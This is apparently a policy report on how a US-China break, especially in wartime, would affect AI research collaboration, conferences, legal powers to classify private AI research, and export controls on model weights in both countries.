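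The losses were larger than the missing co-authors' share of the work. If one of a paper's four authors was American, that share would be a quarter of a paper, but the estimated loss to the other three was about a whole paper, as if it couldn't have existed without the American. A good co-author may supply the question, the equipment or the judgement that an experiment isn't worth running, and readers of the finished paper get little of this.

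Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that, without the fall in joint work, Chinese researchers would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. The total number of Chinese papers was only about 4% lower as a result. Output in top journals kept rising, so the break with American science appears to have substantially reduced China's best work without stopping its growth.

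These estimates fit AI imperfectly. Computer science is one of 16 fields in the study, and AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, which a ranking of journals does not cover. The data end in 2021, after two pandemic years, and the European comparison removes the pandemic's effect only if the pandemic disrupted American and European ties with China equally. Li and Wang, who used a similar design, found considerably smaller losses.

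Jia and colleagues found that American life scientists who had worked with Chinese collaborators also became less productive after 2018, and that the drop per person was about as large as for the Chinese researchers. In 2018, 146,000 Chinese researchers had American co-authors and 99,000 American researchers had Chinese ones, so more people were exposed on the Chinese side.

Flynn and colleagues found that after 2018 fewer Chinese students enrolled in American doctoral programmes and Chinese authors cited American work less, though American authors cited Chinese work as much as before. Chinese authors who had cited American research kept up with those who had cited British research. Taken with the other results, this suggests that losing partners did more harm than reading less American work, although Chinese scientists could still read any American paper they wanted.

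### Closing conferences in the 1980s

The American government had already tried to control scientific meetings during the Cold War. In February 1980, weeks after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Commerce Department warned the organisers of a small meeting on computer memory that export rules applied to it, and they withdrew their invitations to Soviet and Eastern European scientists. The State Department also refused visas to Soviet scientists who planned to attend a meeting on lasers and fusion.

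Two years later, in August 1982, the Defense Department stopped researchers at the last minute from presenting papers at the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers symposium in San Diego. Ackland and Atlas, in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, counted more than 90 withdrawals among some 500 papers, and other counts reach nearly 150. According to IEEE Spectrum's *News from Washington* (1982), an official explained that the papers contained sensitive data and that Soviet and other foreign scientists were attending.

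Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to withdraw two papers on atmospheric physics. The government had paid for his research but had not classified it, and his university didn't allow secret research. He said everything in the papers came from published sources or his own experiment. Officials later moved to clear many of the withdrawn papers for the published proceedings. In those cases, the ban prevented the talk and the discussion after it but only delayed publication.

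That September the National Academies published *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), which is still a reference point in American policy. The panel behind it, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, accepted that the Soviet Union was obtaining a good deal of Western technology, but found that very little of it came through open scientific communication. It recommended leaving most university research unrestricted and classifying the work that clearly needed secrecy.

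For a small grey area in between, the panel proposed limited controls if four conditions all held: the technology was moving quickly from basic science to application; it had identifiable military uses; the Soviet Union stood to gain soon from learning about it; and the United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. Much AI research would meet the first two conditions, and some would meet the third with China in place of the Soviet Union. Most AI research would fail the fourth, because Chinese laboratories are a leading source.

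The Pentagon was still restricting meetings in April 1985, when it limited about 30 papers at another meeting of the same optical society, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*. It barred the presentation of some papers and allowed the others only in sessions closed to foreigners. The scientists held Defense Department grants and had agreed to let the government review their papers before publication.

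On 21 September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), under which the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. Where national security requires control over such research at universities and laboratories, and the research is federally funded, the government should classify it. The directive made it harder for agencies to restrict unclassified findings just before a conference.

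The directive protects only part of AI research. It defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and distinguishes it from proprietary research, which companies ordinarily keep to themselves. The definition covers a university paper on a new training method but not an unpublished method at OpenAI. The directive is a presidential instruction to federal agencies rather than a law, so another president could withdraw it in wartime.

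### Sanctions lists and visas since 2019

Recent restrictions have mostly depended on a researcher's employer rather than a paper's content. In May 2019 the Commerce Department barred Americans from supplying Huawei with many goods and technologies without a licence. IEEE, the engineering society, then told its journal editors not to use Huawei employees as peer reviewers, though they could still submit papers and attend meetings. Chinese scientists protested, some resigned from editorial posts, and the China Computer Federation suspended its dealings with one of IEEE's societies. IEEE dropped the rule within days, after the Commerce Department clarified how the export rules applied to publishing.

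The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026 followed much the same course. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the ban, which NeurIPS withdrew after four days, came from the handbook's link to a Treasury search tool. The handbook's own text named only the narrower list, though it also excluded anyone whom NeurIPS "reasonably believes" represents a listed body or has ties to one.

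The CCF responded two days after the handbook appeared. It urged researchers to boycott NeurIPS and threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chinese universities use that list when they assess their staff. Senior researchers also gave up roles at the conference, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

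After the organisers apologised, the China Association for Science and Technology kept its ban on funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 but softened its terms, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國科協：不資助學者參加2026年NeurIPS會議*. Scholars could attend with other funding, and the association said it would not interfere with submissions or attach political meaning to them. It would not automatically accept NeurIPS 2026 papers in its own programmes, but authors could ask the relevant national society to assess them.

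Individual researchers were more cautious than the official wording required. A Chinese scientist who had helped run peer review at NeurIPS told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared for their careers. Ren Mengye of New York University, who handled communications for the 2025 conference, said people worried about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university.

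Official rankings may matter little to authors, as another conference shows. The CCF had recently downgraded the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's oldest meetings, from its top category to the second. According to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, Chinese authors still sent the 2026 meeting more than 4,000 papers, over 60% of the total. The organisers accepted 541 of them.

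Getting to the meeting in Bremen, Germany, was harder. China had 669 registered participants, more than any other country, but 雷峰网's reporter saw far fewer in the halls. An Bo, one of the meeting's programme organisers, blamed strict visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou, who had refused many applicants. The absent researchers still had papers in the conference, but colleagues could not question them in person.

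Conference organisers have begun to choose venues with visas in mind. NeurIPS added a site in Mexico City in 2025, partly because some participants had trouble getting American visas. For 2026 it spread 102 workshops across Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, and asked workshop organisers which city they preferred (NeurIPS, 2026). IJCAI will meet in Kyoto in 2027. Participants do not need an American visa to attend a meeting in a third country, but American sanctions and Chinese funding rules still apply.

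### What a wartime break would remove

A war would probably end most joint papers, visits and shared conferences quickly. At NeurIPS, this would affect the roughly 3% of papers with authors in both countries. The loss would be greater than that figure implies, because the China Initiative studies suggest that joint work matters more to the researchers who do it than their share of authorship would indicate. American universities would also lose Chinese students. A professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that he already finds it very hard to attract any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

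Chinese institutions account for about 40% of the affiliations on ICLR's posters, and American institutions account for about 40% of those on its talks. Researchers in each country could still read the other's public papers as long as authors posted them and governments left the websites open, but they could not ask the authors what they had tried first and why it failed.

If both governments also stopped publication, far more would disappear. American and Chinese institutions together account for about 70% of affiliations on both posters and talks at ICLR. Each side would keep its own work, at least inside its secret programmes, but a researcher in Seoul or Toronto would lose about that share of the new conference literature.

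Researchers in third countries could maintain some indirect contact between the two sides if papers stayed public. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) traced joint papers and citations between 2000 and 2021 and found that Japan, Canada, Italy, Australia, France and Spain grew closer to both the United States and China, while Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. A group in Tokyo that works with both sides could pass on methods and judgements that the two sides no longer discussed with each other, though an American ally at war would come under pressure to stop. Joint papers would also keep appearing for some months after collaboration ended, as researchers published work they had already begun.

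## Legal analysis: the power to classify private AI research

Private companies and universities do most AI research, and the American government has no general power to make them keep their own discoveries secret. It has several narrower powers, which Congress and past presidents created mainly for weapons, patents and trade. Whether these powers could stop a particular paper depends on who paid for the work, what the authors have already done with it, and how much secrecy judges would accept.

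### What the American instruments cover

The government classifies most official secrets under an executive order, and the 2009 order doesn't cover purely private work. It also bars classifying basic scientific research not clearly related to national security. A president could rewrite the order at any time, but that alone wouldn't bind researchers who had never worked for the government or taken its money.

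If an AI company does research under a Defense Department contract, officials can classify the results, and the contract can require the company to submit manuscripts for review before publishing them. Courts enforce such promises. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits of Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book on the Vietnam War without submitting it for review, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained secrets.

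The "born secret" rule in the Atomic Energy Act does apply to private work. It covers data on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing the material for them, and on using that material to generate energy. The data is secret even if nobody has marked it so, so a student who worked out a bomb design at home, with no government money, would already hold secret information. The Act might well cover a chatbot's instructions for building a warhead, but not the method used to train the chatbot.

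The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the law behind George Davida's secrecy order, applies only when someone seeks a patent, but it does so regardless of who funded the work. An order normally lasts a year and officials can renew it, but one in force during a war lasts until a year after the fighting ends. According to Patent Office figures collected by the Federation of American Scientists, more than 5,000 orders were in force in every year of the 2010s. An AI lab can avoid the Act by not applying for a patent. American law also lets inventors publish first and apply within a year.

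Export rules cover private technology with no link to the government. The Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone sends controlled technology abroad or reveals it to a foreigner inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. But the rules exclude published material, including papers and software that anyone can obtain, and manuscripts that authors send to a journal or an open conference with the aim of publishing them. Commerce wrote this exclusion and could narrow it, though that would revive the free-speech arguments made in Bernstein and Junger.

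When Commerce first controlled model weights, in January 2025, it kept the exclusion. The rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) notes that it exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the strongest published one. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. Commerce soon said it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

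In June 2026 the department made a much wider claim when it told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people working in its own American offices. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other is a power to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia.

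Neither ground had been used this way before. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who queries the model never sees its weights or code, and that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The military-intelligence power covers a list of countries, whereas the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Even if Commerce's reading is right, the power it cited applies only to items subject to the export rules, so a similar letter couldn't recall a paper that was already public.

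Emergency economic law is no better suited to stopping the publication of papers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency block many dealings with foreigners, but an amendment bars its use against "informational materials". Mark and Scher explain that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the armed forces, lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, stop people from hoarding scarce materials and demand information from companies. The president could therefore use it to move chips to a state programme and leave other labs short, but nothing in it clearly allows a ban on publication. An administration might try to use the act indirectly, by making a company accept a government contract and then classifying what the company produced under that contract.

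### The Progressive case

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts are most hostile to a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of the Vietnam War. Lawyers often take the test from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case, under which the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A 1931 ruling allows the government to block some publications in wartime, such as the sailing dates of troopships.

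In 1979 *The Progressive* magazine planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced the explanation together from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons factories. The government argued that the Atomic Energy Act made the result secret wherever he had found the parts. A federal trial judge stopped publication. He accepted that his order infringed the magazine's rights, but compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime and feared that wrongly allowing publication might help bring about a nuclear war.

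The order lasted about six months, until another newspaper published a letter containing much the same information and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then printed its article. No higher court ruled on the "born secret" rule, so the main precedent for suppressing private scientific information is one trial judge's temporary order.

The judge also had advantages that a judge in an AI case would lack. Congress had passed a law on the exact subject of the case, and everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher observe that the government would need comparably hard evidence of the damage an AI paper would cause.

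### Whether weights are speech

A release freeze raises a separate constitutional question because the developer wants to publish a file of numbers that nobody reads. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), Rozenshtein argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Mark and Scher agree, and think courts would probably protect training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach. On their view, a government could restrict the weights more easily than a paper explaining how to train the model.

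Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, published the opposite view, that language models are made from expression and produce it, so they have a strong claim to be "pure speech". A court that accepted this would probably apply strict scrutiny, which upholds a restriction only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a position in between, treating AI systems as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. Courts often apply a less strict test to rules that aren't aimed at a message, requiring an important interest and a reasonable link between the rule and that interest.

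The Supreme Court hasn't settled the matter, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends writing free-speech protections into any licensing law without waiting for it to do so. Mark and Scher list what courts have required of licensing schemes for speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. A wartime freeze on all releases would lack these safeguards unless its drafters added them.

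### The argument for licensing and classification

Mark and Scher (2025) examine in detail how the government might guard against AI systems that nobody can control, by licensing the most capable models before release and classifying the research behind them. They think waiting for a catastrophe would be too late. They expect licensing to survive in court if Congress writes the law carefully, because licensing sets conditions for release instead of banning expression, and because the Supreme Court has accepted national security as a reason to restrict speech without proof of an imminent attack.

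They expect classification to be much harder to defend. Academic research has strong protection, and commercial research probably has some. Marking a privately written paper "secret" wouldn't stop its author from publishing, so the government would have to go to court, which would treat an order blocking publication as a prior restraint. They propose modeling the law on the Atomic Energy Act and including evidence in it that publication would cause grave and immediate harm.

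In their view, either policy would need a new law. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own powers. Ordinary rule-making is also slow. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment 30 to 60, and review of the final version another 90, for a total of at least seven months. The open-weight lag is about four months, so a rule aimed at one generation of models could take effect after open-weight developers had caught up. However, rules on military or foreign affairs can skip public comment, and wartime rules on AI would probably qualify.

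The argument has weak points. On its page for Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the sponsor calls the work a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. The comparison between weights and machine-readable code relies on the *Bernstein* appeal decision, which the court later withdrew. The "direct, immediate, and irreparable" test comes from an opinion that only one other justice joined, so a court might accept a weaker showing in wartime.

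War could also help the government's case by letting it argue a more familiar kind of harm. The government could tell a judge that an enemy was reading American papers and using them in weapons, and would no longer need to persuade the judge that a future system might escape human control. But the comparison with troopships is still poor. A sailing date matters for a few days and has no civilian use, while a training method is useful for years to hospitals, banks and universities as well as armies.

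### A paper that halves the cost of training

Suppose a university team funded only by private money finds a way to halve the cost of training a large model, from $100 million to $50 million, and wants to post a paper about it online next week.

Nothing in current American law could reliably stop the team from publishing its method. The government neither owns the work nor commissioned it. The method has nothing to do with nuclear energy, nobody has applied for a patent, and the export rules exclude what the team publishes. Officials could ask a judge to block publication without a statute authorizing it, as they did over the Pentagon Papers, but they would probably lose. They could also ask the team to wait. A warning with no legal force can work for a while, as Joseph Meyer's 1977 letter about encryption research did.

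The answer changes with the team's circumstances:

| Circumstances | What could stop the paper |
|---|---|
| Private money, no patent application | Persuasion only |
| Private money, patent application already filed | A secrecy order, if it arrives before the paper appears |
| Federal grant for basic research | Classification, though policy since 1985 (NSDD-189) favours leaving such results open |
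| Defence contract with pre-publication review | Refusal at review, or classification |
| Private money, after Congress passes an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act | Threat of prosecution, and a court order if the judge finds the harm grave enough |

No AI counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act exists, though a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 resembles one in some respects. According to Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, it would ban systems that exceed human abilities, create a Department of AI and require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced system. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) notes that the bill's maximum penalty of 20 years in prison is similar to that for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.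 These provisions concern building and deploying systems, but a true counterpart would also have to cover knowledge, such as any unpublished method that cuts the cost of training a frontier model by more than a set amount.

Under that law, the team's idea would be secret as soon as they had it. They would have to submit the paper for review, and sharing a draft with an uncleared colleague could be a crime. A judge might still refuse to block publication, since an enemy would benefit from cheaper training only after adapting the method and running it on enough chips. But few professors would risk prison to test the law in court, so it could silence most university teams even if the government would have lost.

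An injunction against publishing a method couldn't stop other people from discovering it. Suppose four foreign groups, working independently, each have a 30% chance of finding the method in a year. The chance that at least one of them finds it within six months, about as long as *The Progressive* had to wait to publish, is 1 − 0.7², or about 51%.

### China's legal position

Chinese law gives officials more latitude to classify private research. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, defines state secrets as matters of national security and interest that officials have restricted to a limited group of people for a set time. It lists science and technology among the fields covered, and its definition doesn't require the state to own the information. The patent law requires a secrecy review before anyone applies abroad for a patent on an invention made in China. Many universities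 also require a secrecy check before an author submits a paper.

China's export law also includes a list of technologies that are banned from export or need a licence. In 2020, while the US government was pressing for a sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms of the kind the app uses, so officials can extend the list quickly when they see a reason. The draft controls of October 2026 could extend it again, to language models. The Chinese rules are less clear than American law about papers and weights that anyone can download.

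China's constitution protects scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. If a Chinese team found the cost-halving method, officials could stop the paper through the university, which the state usually runs, and the authors would have no equivalent of the Progressive case to rely on. Beijing has so far made little use of this power against machine learning research.

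### Checking compliance

A government that banned publication would still have to find out who was breaking the rule. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with restrictions on research. They are meant for an international agreement to halt work on the most advanced AI, which is harder to police than secrecy because inspectors would have to detect research that people never publish. Several would still suit a classification law.

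Pre-publication review is the most direct option. High-risk organisations would submit their results before publishing, and automated classifiers could speed up the reading. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. Finding cleared reviewers who could recognise the one important paper, and making a hostile author submit it, would be much harder than getting through the reading. At an hour per paper, about eleven full-time people could review the 20,000 or so papers that NeurIPS receives in a year.

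Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find hidden projects. Declared labs could accept automated reviews of their code or resident auditors, like the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has kept at power plants since 1978. He estimates that between thousands and tens of thousands of people could advance the frontier, which is few enough to watch.

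The equipment is harder to monitor. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or roughly one server. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea works at full scale takes far more chips and is easier to detect, so inspectors would be more likely to catch a team using a new method than a team devising one. AI systems that do research themselves would make hidden work even harder to find, because anyone with their weights can copy the systems.

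He guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI work to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Under classification, research could continue inside the state programme, so the same fear of prosecution would mostly reduce publication and open discussion.

### What a government would choose to do

Governments don't always use the powers they have. The United States could classify far more of the research it pays for, but it has mostly left university work open. Congress could pass an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act, yet in September 2026 Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* found little sign that lawmakers would pass even a first federal law on AI models. President Trump has resisted calls for closer oversight.

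An administration may also act before its authority is clear. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes how Commerce supported a bill to let it regulate remote access to chips, then did so by rule in November 2026 without waiting for Congress. The June letter to Anthropic was similar. Commerce never published it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and Commerce let Fable back on the market on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Anthropic had obeyed within days, when the lawsuit had barely begun. That June, another developer limited a new release to approved partners at the government's request.

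War would make Congress more willing to act. Eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt signed a law that let the government censor mail, cables and broadcasts crossing the border, though the domestic press stayed under voluntary rules. A wartime president today would probably begin with contracts and letters to the few frontier AI companies, which depend on the government for chip export licences and would have reasons of their own to help. University papers would be harder to stop, because the government would need a new law and might still lose in court.

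## Observation: controls on AI models adopted or proposed without a war

Peacetime controls give some idea of what governments would restrict in a war. Since 2025 the United States and China have both drawn up controls on AI models and have had to decide how to treat models and papers that anyone can download. China's controls matter more for open weights, because Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models.

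### Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. Of the 23 AI entries in the draft, 6 prohibit export and 17 restrict it by requiring a licence. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the government has lately used the catalogue mostly for rare earths, magnets and battery materials. Foreign buyers depend on Chinese suppliers for these, so the catalogue gives Beijing leverage.

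The new entries aren't law yet. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still called the text a consultation draft in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). Officials had consulted the industry before publishing it. UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記* cites Beijing lawyers who compared the draft with an earlier version and found that it addressed several of the companies' concerns.

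From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the export with the commerce ministry, even if the export had already begun. This registration is separate from a licence. ChinaTalk found no such interim duty in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and thinks the ministry wants data to help it decide what to license.

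The duty covers selling a technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, and letting a foreign owner take control of it. ChinaTalk connects the coverage of foreign control with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators made the parties reverse the deal.

An open-weight release doesn't fit this list neatly, because the developer has no particular foreign customer, but companies have treated it as covered. Within a week, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said its filing covered some models it had just released and some it was about to release.

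### Which models need a licence

Under the draft, companies would need a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including their weights, source code, architecture and methods for faster training. A model is covered if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export.

The calculation test has no effect for now, because no Chinese model had reached its threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. ChinaTalk points out that an American executive order used the same threshold in 2023.

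The parameter test covers some models that the calculation test misses. Chinese labs are short of chips, so they often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token, or piece of text. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, an invented but plausible figure, it needed about 1.7 × 10²⁵ calculations, far below the threshold. A model of the same total size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 4.3 × 10²⁶.

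The ranking test is much vaguer. It can draw on public evaluations of overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft names no ranking body. No Chinese model was in the top twenty of Arena's overall list for mid-November. But according to The Wire China (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place on a leaderboard for website coding within a day of its release in July. A cheap model could qualify because many people use it, and an unusually safe model could qualify because of its safety.

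The draft also restricts models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Reports disagree about whether this restriction is separate from the tests of size and ranking. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) suggests that a model needs a licence only if it is trained on such data and is also large or highly ranked. Two law firms' analyses, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treat the two as separate entries, so a large model would need a licence whatever its training data. The law firms' reading is probably the better one because they analyse the draft entry by entry.

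### Kimi K3 and a successor

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it meets the size test. However, the ministries propose to exempt technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot has published Kimi K3's weights, so the controls would not cover them, but they would cover any training code that Moonshot kept private.

Suppose Moonshot has finished a successor of the same size but hasn't released it. The company's obligations depend on how the model reaches people abroad.

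| What Moonshot does | Under the draft catalogue | Since 16 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves Kimi K3's published weights online | No licence | No registration |
| Sells access to the successor through an API or app in China | No licence | Not a listed case |
| Publishes the successor's weights | Licence, which the ministry promises to grant automatically | Registration, judging by DeepSeek and MiniMax |
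| Runs the successor on its own servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic | Unclear |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Ordinary licence | Registration |

Moonshot published the weights of a successor of the same size, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 5 November, about three weeks after the registration duty began. The release needed no licence under the new entries because they were still a draft. ChinaTalk had noted that companies had an incentive to rush out large models before the text was final, but Moonshot may simply have had the model ready.

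Officials can take nine weeks to process an ordinary export licence, about half of the four months by which open-weight models trail closed ones. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, an exporter must get approval in principle before serious negotiations and then apply for the licence after signing a contract. The first step can take 30 working days and the second another 15. The procedure is also designed for exports with a customer and a contract, which an open release does not have.

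Open releases of large models would therefore depend on the automatic licences. The ministry told reporters, in answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), that these licences are basically granted as soon as a company files. If the ministry adopted the draft and later stopped granting the licences, Chinese companies could no longer lawfully publish the weights of their largest new models, though they could still sell access from servers in China. This would be a release freeze for those models, imposed by changing how the government handles applications.

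### Why Alibaba kept its weights

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after comments closed, without publishing its weights. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, so it would meet the size test. But the draft does not explain the decision well. An open release would have qualified for the promised automatic licence, and in November Alibaba would only have had to register. Moonshot had published a larger model eleven days earlier.

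The change is also smaller than it looks, because Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, its largest models of 2025. Stan contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026) is more accurate in contrasting it only with some models in the Qwen family. Alibaba said it would soon offer smaller versions of Qwen4, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

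Alibaba has a commercial reason to keep a flagship model closed. Once the weights are public, any hosting company can run it and undercut the developer's price.

Fear of misuse may also have played a part. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models before releasing them, and those of Alibaba's new model are also weaker. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models were approaching the point where they could do real harm.

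The draft may have made Chinese companies more cautious, even though it leaves them free to publish most models. Its prohibited entries include AI tools that write and adapt malicious code to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, and automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies. A model that is very good at writing software may also be good at attacking it, and a company couldn't be sure whether officials would treat such a model as a general assistant or a prohibited weapon. Removing the model's attack skills lowers that risk, and keeping its weights in China lowers it further.

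### American controls on closed weights

The United States took the opposite approach, controlling closed weights and leaving open ones alone. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the rule on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of such models abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and eighteen close partners. The department exempted published weights because it judged that their benefits exceeded their risks for the time being.

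The rule never took effect in practice. Besides controlling weights, it limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, and Nvidia and Oracle, which sell chips and computing power, campaigned against it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole rule. Officials complained that it burdened American firms and offended the countries it put in a second tier. Neither complaint was mainly about weights, so the withdrawal is weak evidence that Washington had decided against controlling them.

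Thirteen months later the same department sent Anthropic the letter that barred all foreigners from two closed models. The order went further than the withdrawn rule, which had made allowances for close partners. It lasted only weeks, but it shows that an administration can oppose a general rule and still impose a harsher control on one company when alarmed.

The US government has been more hesitant to restrict Chinese open-weight models. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model became popular in the United States, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to ban all imports of AI technology developed in China, with prison terms of up to 20 years. Congress has not passed it. Several federal agencies and states barred DeepSeek's app, but only from official devices. The House committee chairmen who studied Chinese models in 2026 also asked for a ban only in federal systems.

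American officials have also threatened individual Chinese developers with investigation, and perhaps sanctions, for distilling American models. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, objected that Washington was treating a commercial matter as a political one. Sanctions could stop Americans from dealing with a developer, but they would not erase the copies of its models that companies such as Airbnb already run. A blanket ban would have hurt those companies at once, though in a war the government would probably care less about that.

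### Lobbying over open weights

Companies, researchers and officials have lobbied on open weights since at least 2024. That year the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency asked for public comments and then advised against restricting open weights. It recommended gathering evidence and preparing to act if the risks grew. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight releases, partly because American models could become a worldwide standard.

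People who want limits stress that developers keep little control over published weights. The attacks with DeepSeek's model gave them an example. Some also worry that American companies are coming to depend on Chinese models that Beijing could influence or cut off. Developers of closed models have a financial interest in such limits. In March 2025 OpenAI described its competitor DeepSeek as state-controlled and urged the American government to consider restricting Chinese models.

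Opponents of limits answer that researchers and defenders need models they can inspect and run on their own machines. Hedlin argued in 2026 that the United States should lead in open-weight models so that fewer people have to rely on Chinese ones. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that closing American models would keep them from universities and small companies but not from China, whose spies could steal the weights. His company, Meta, made its money from advertising rather than selling access to models, so open releases cost it little. Investors and start-ups that build on free models also had money at stake.

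An American limit would stop American releases but not Chinese ones, so users who wanted open weights would download more Chinese models. This makes the opponents' case hard to answer in peacetime. Their argument would be much weaker if China froze its own releases, as it easily could under the draft catalogue. But if only one country kept releasing, it would have the whole market for new open-weight models, which might tempt one of the governments to stay open.

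### Export controls and classification

None of these measures classifies research. Under Announcement 48, a researcher at Moonshot could still explain a training method to someone at a rival lab in Shanghai without a licence, and the rival could build on it. Even an export control that works perfectly only keeps knowledge inside the country, so in the five-group example, groups in the same country could go on sharing with one another. Classification would cut off the groups outside the secret project.

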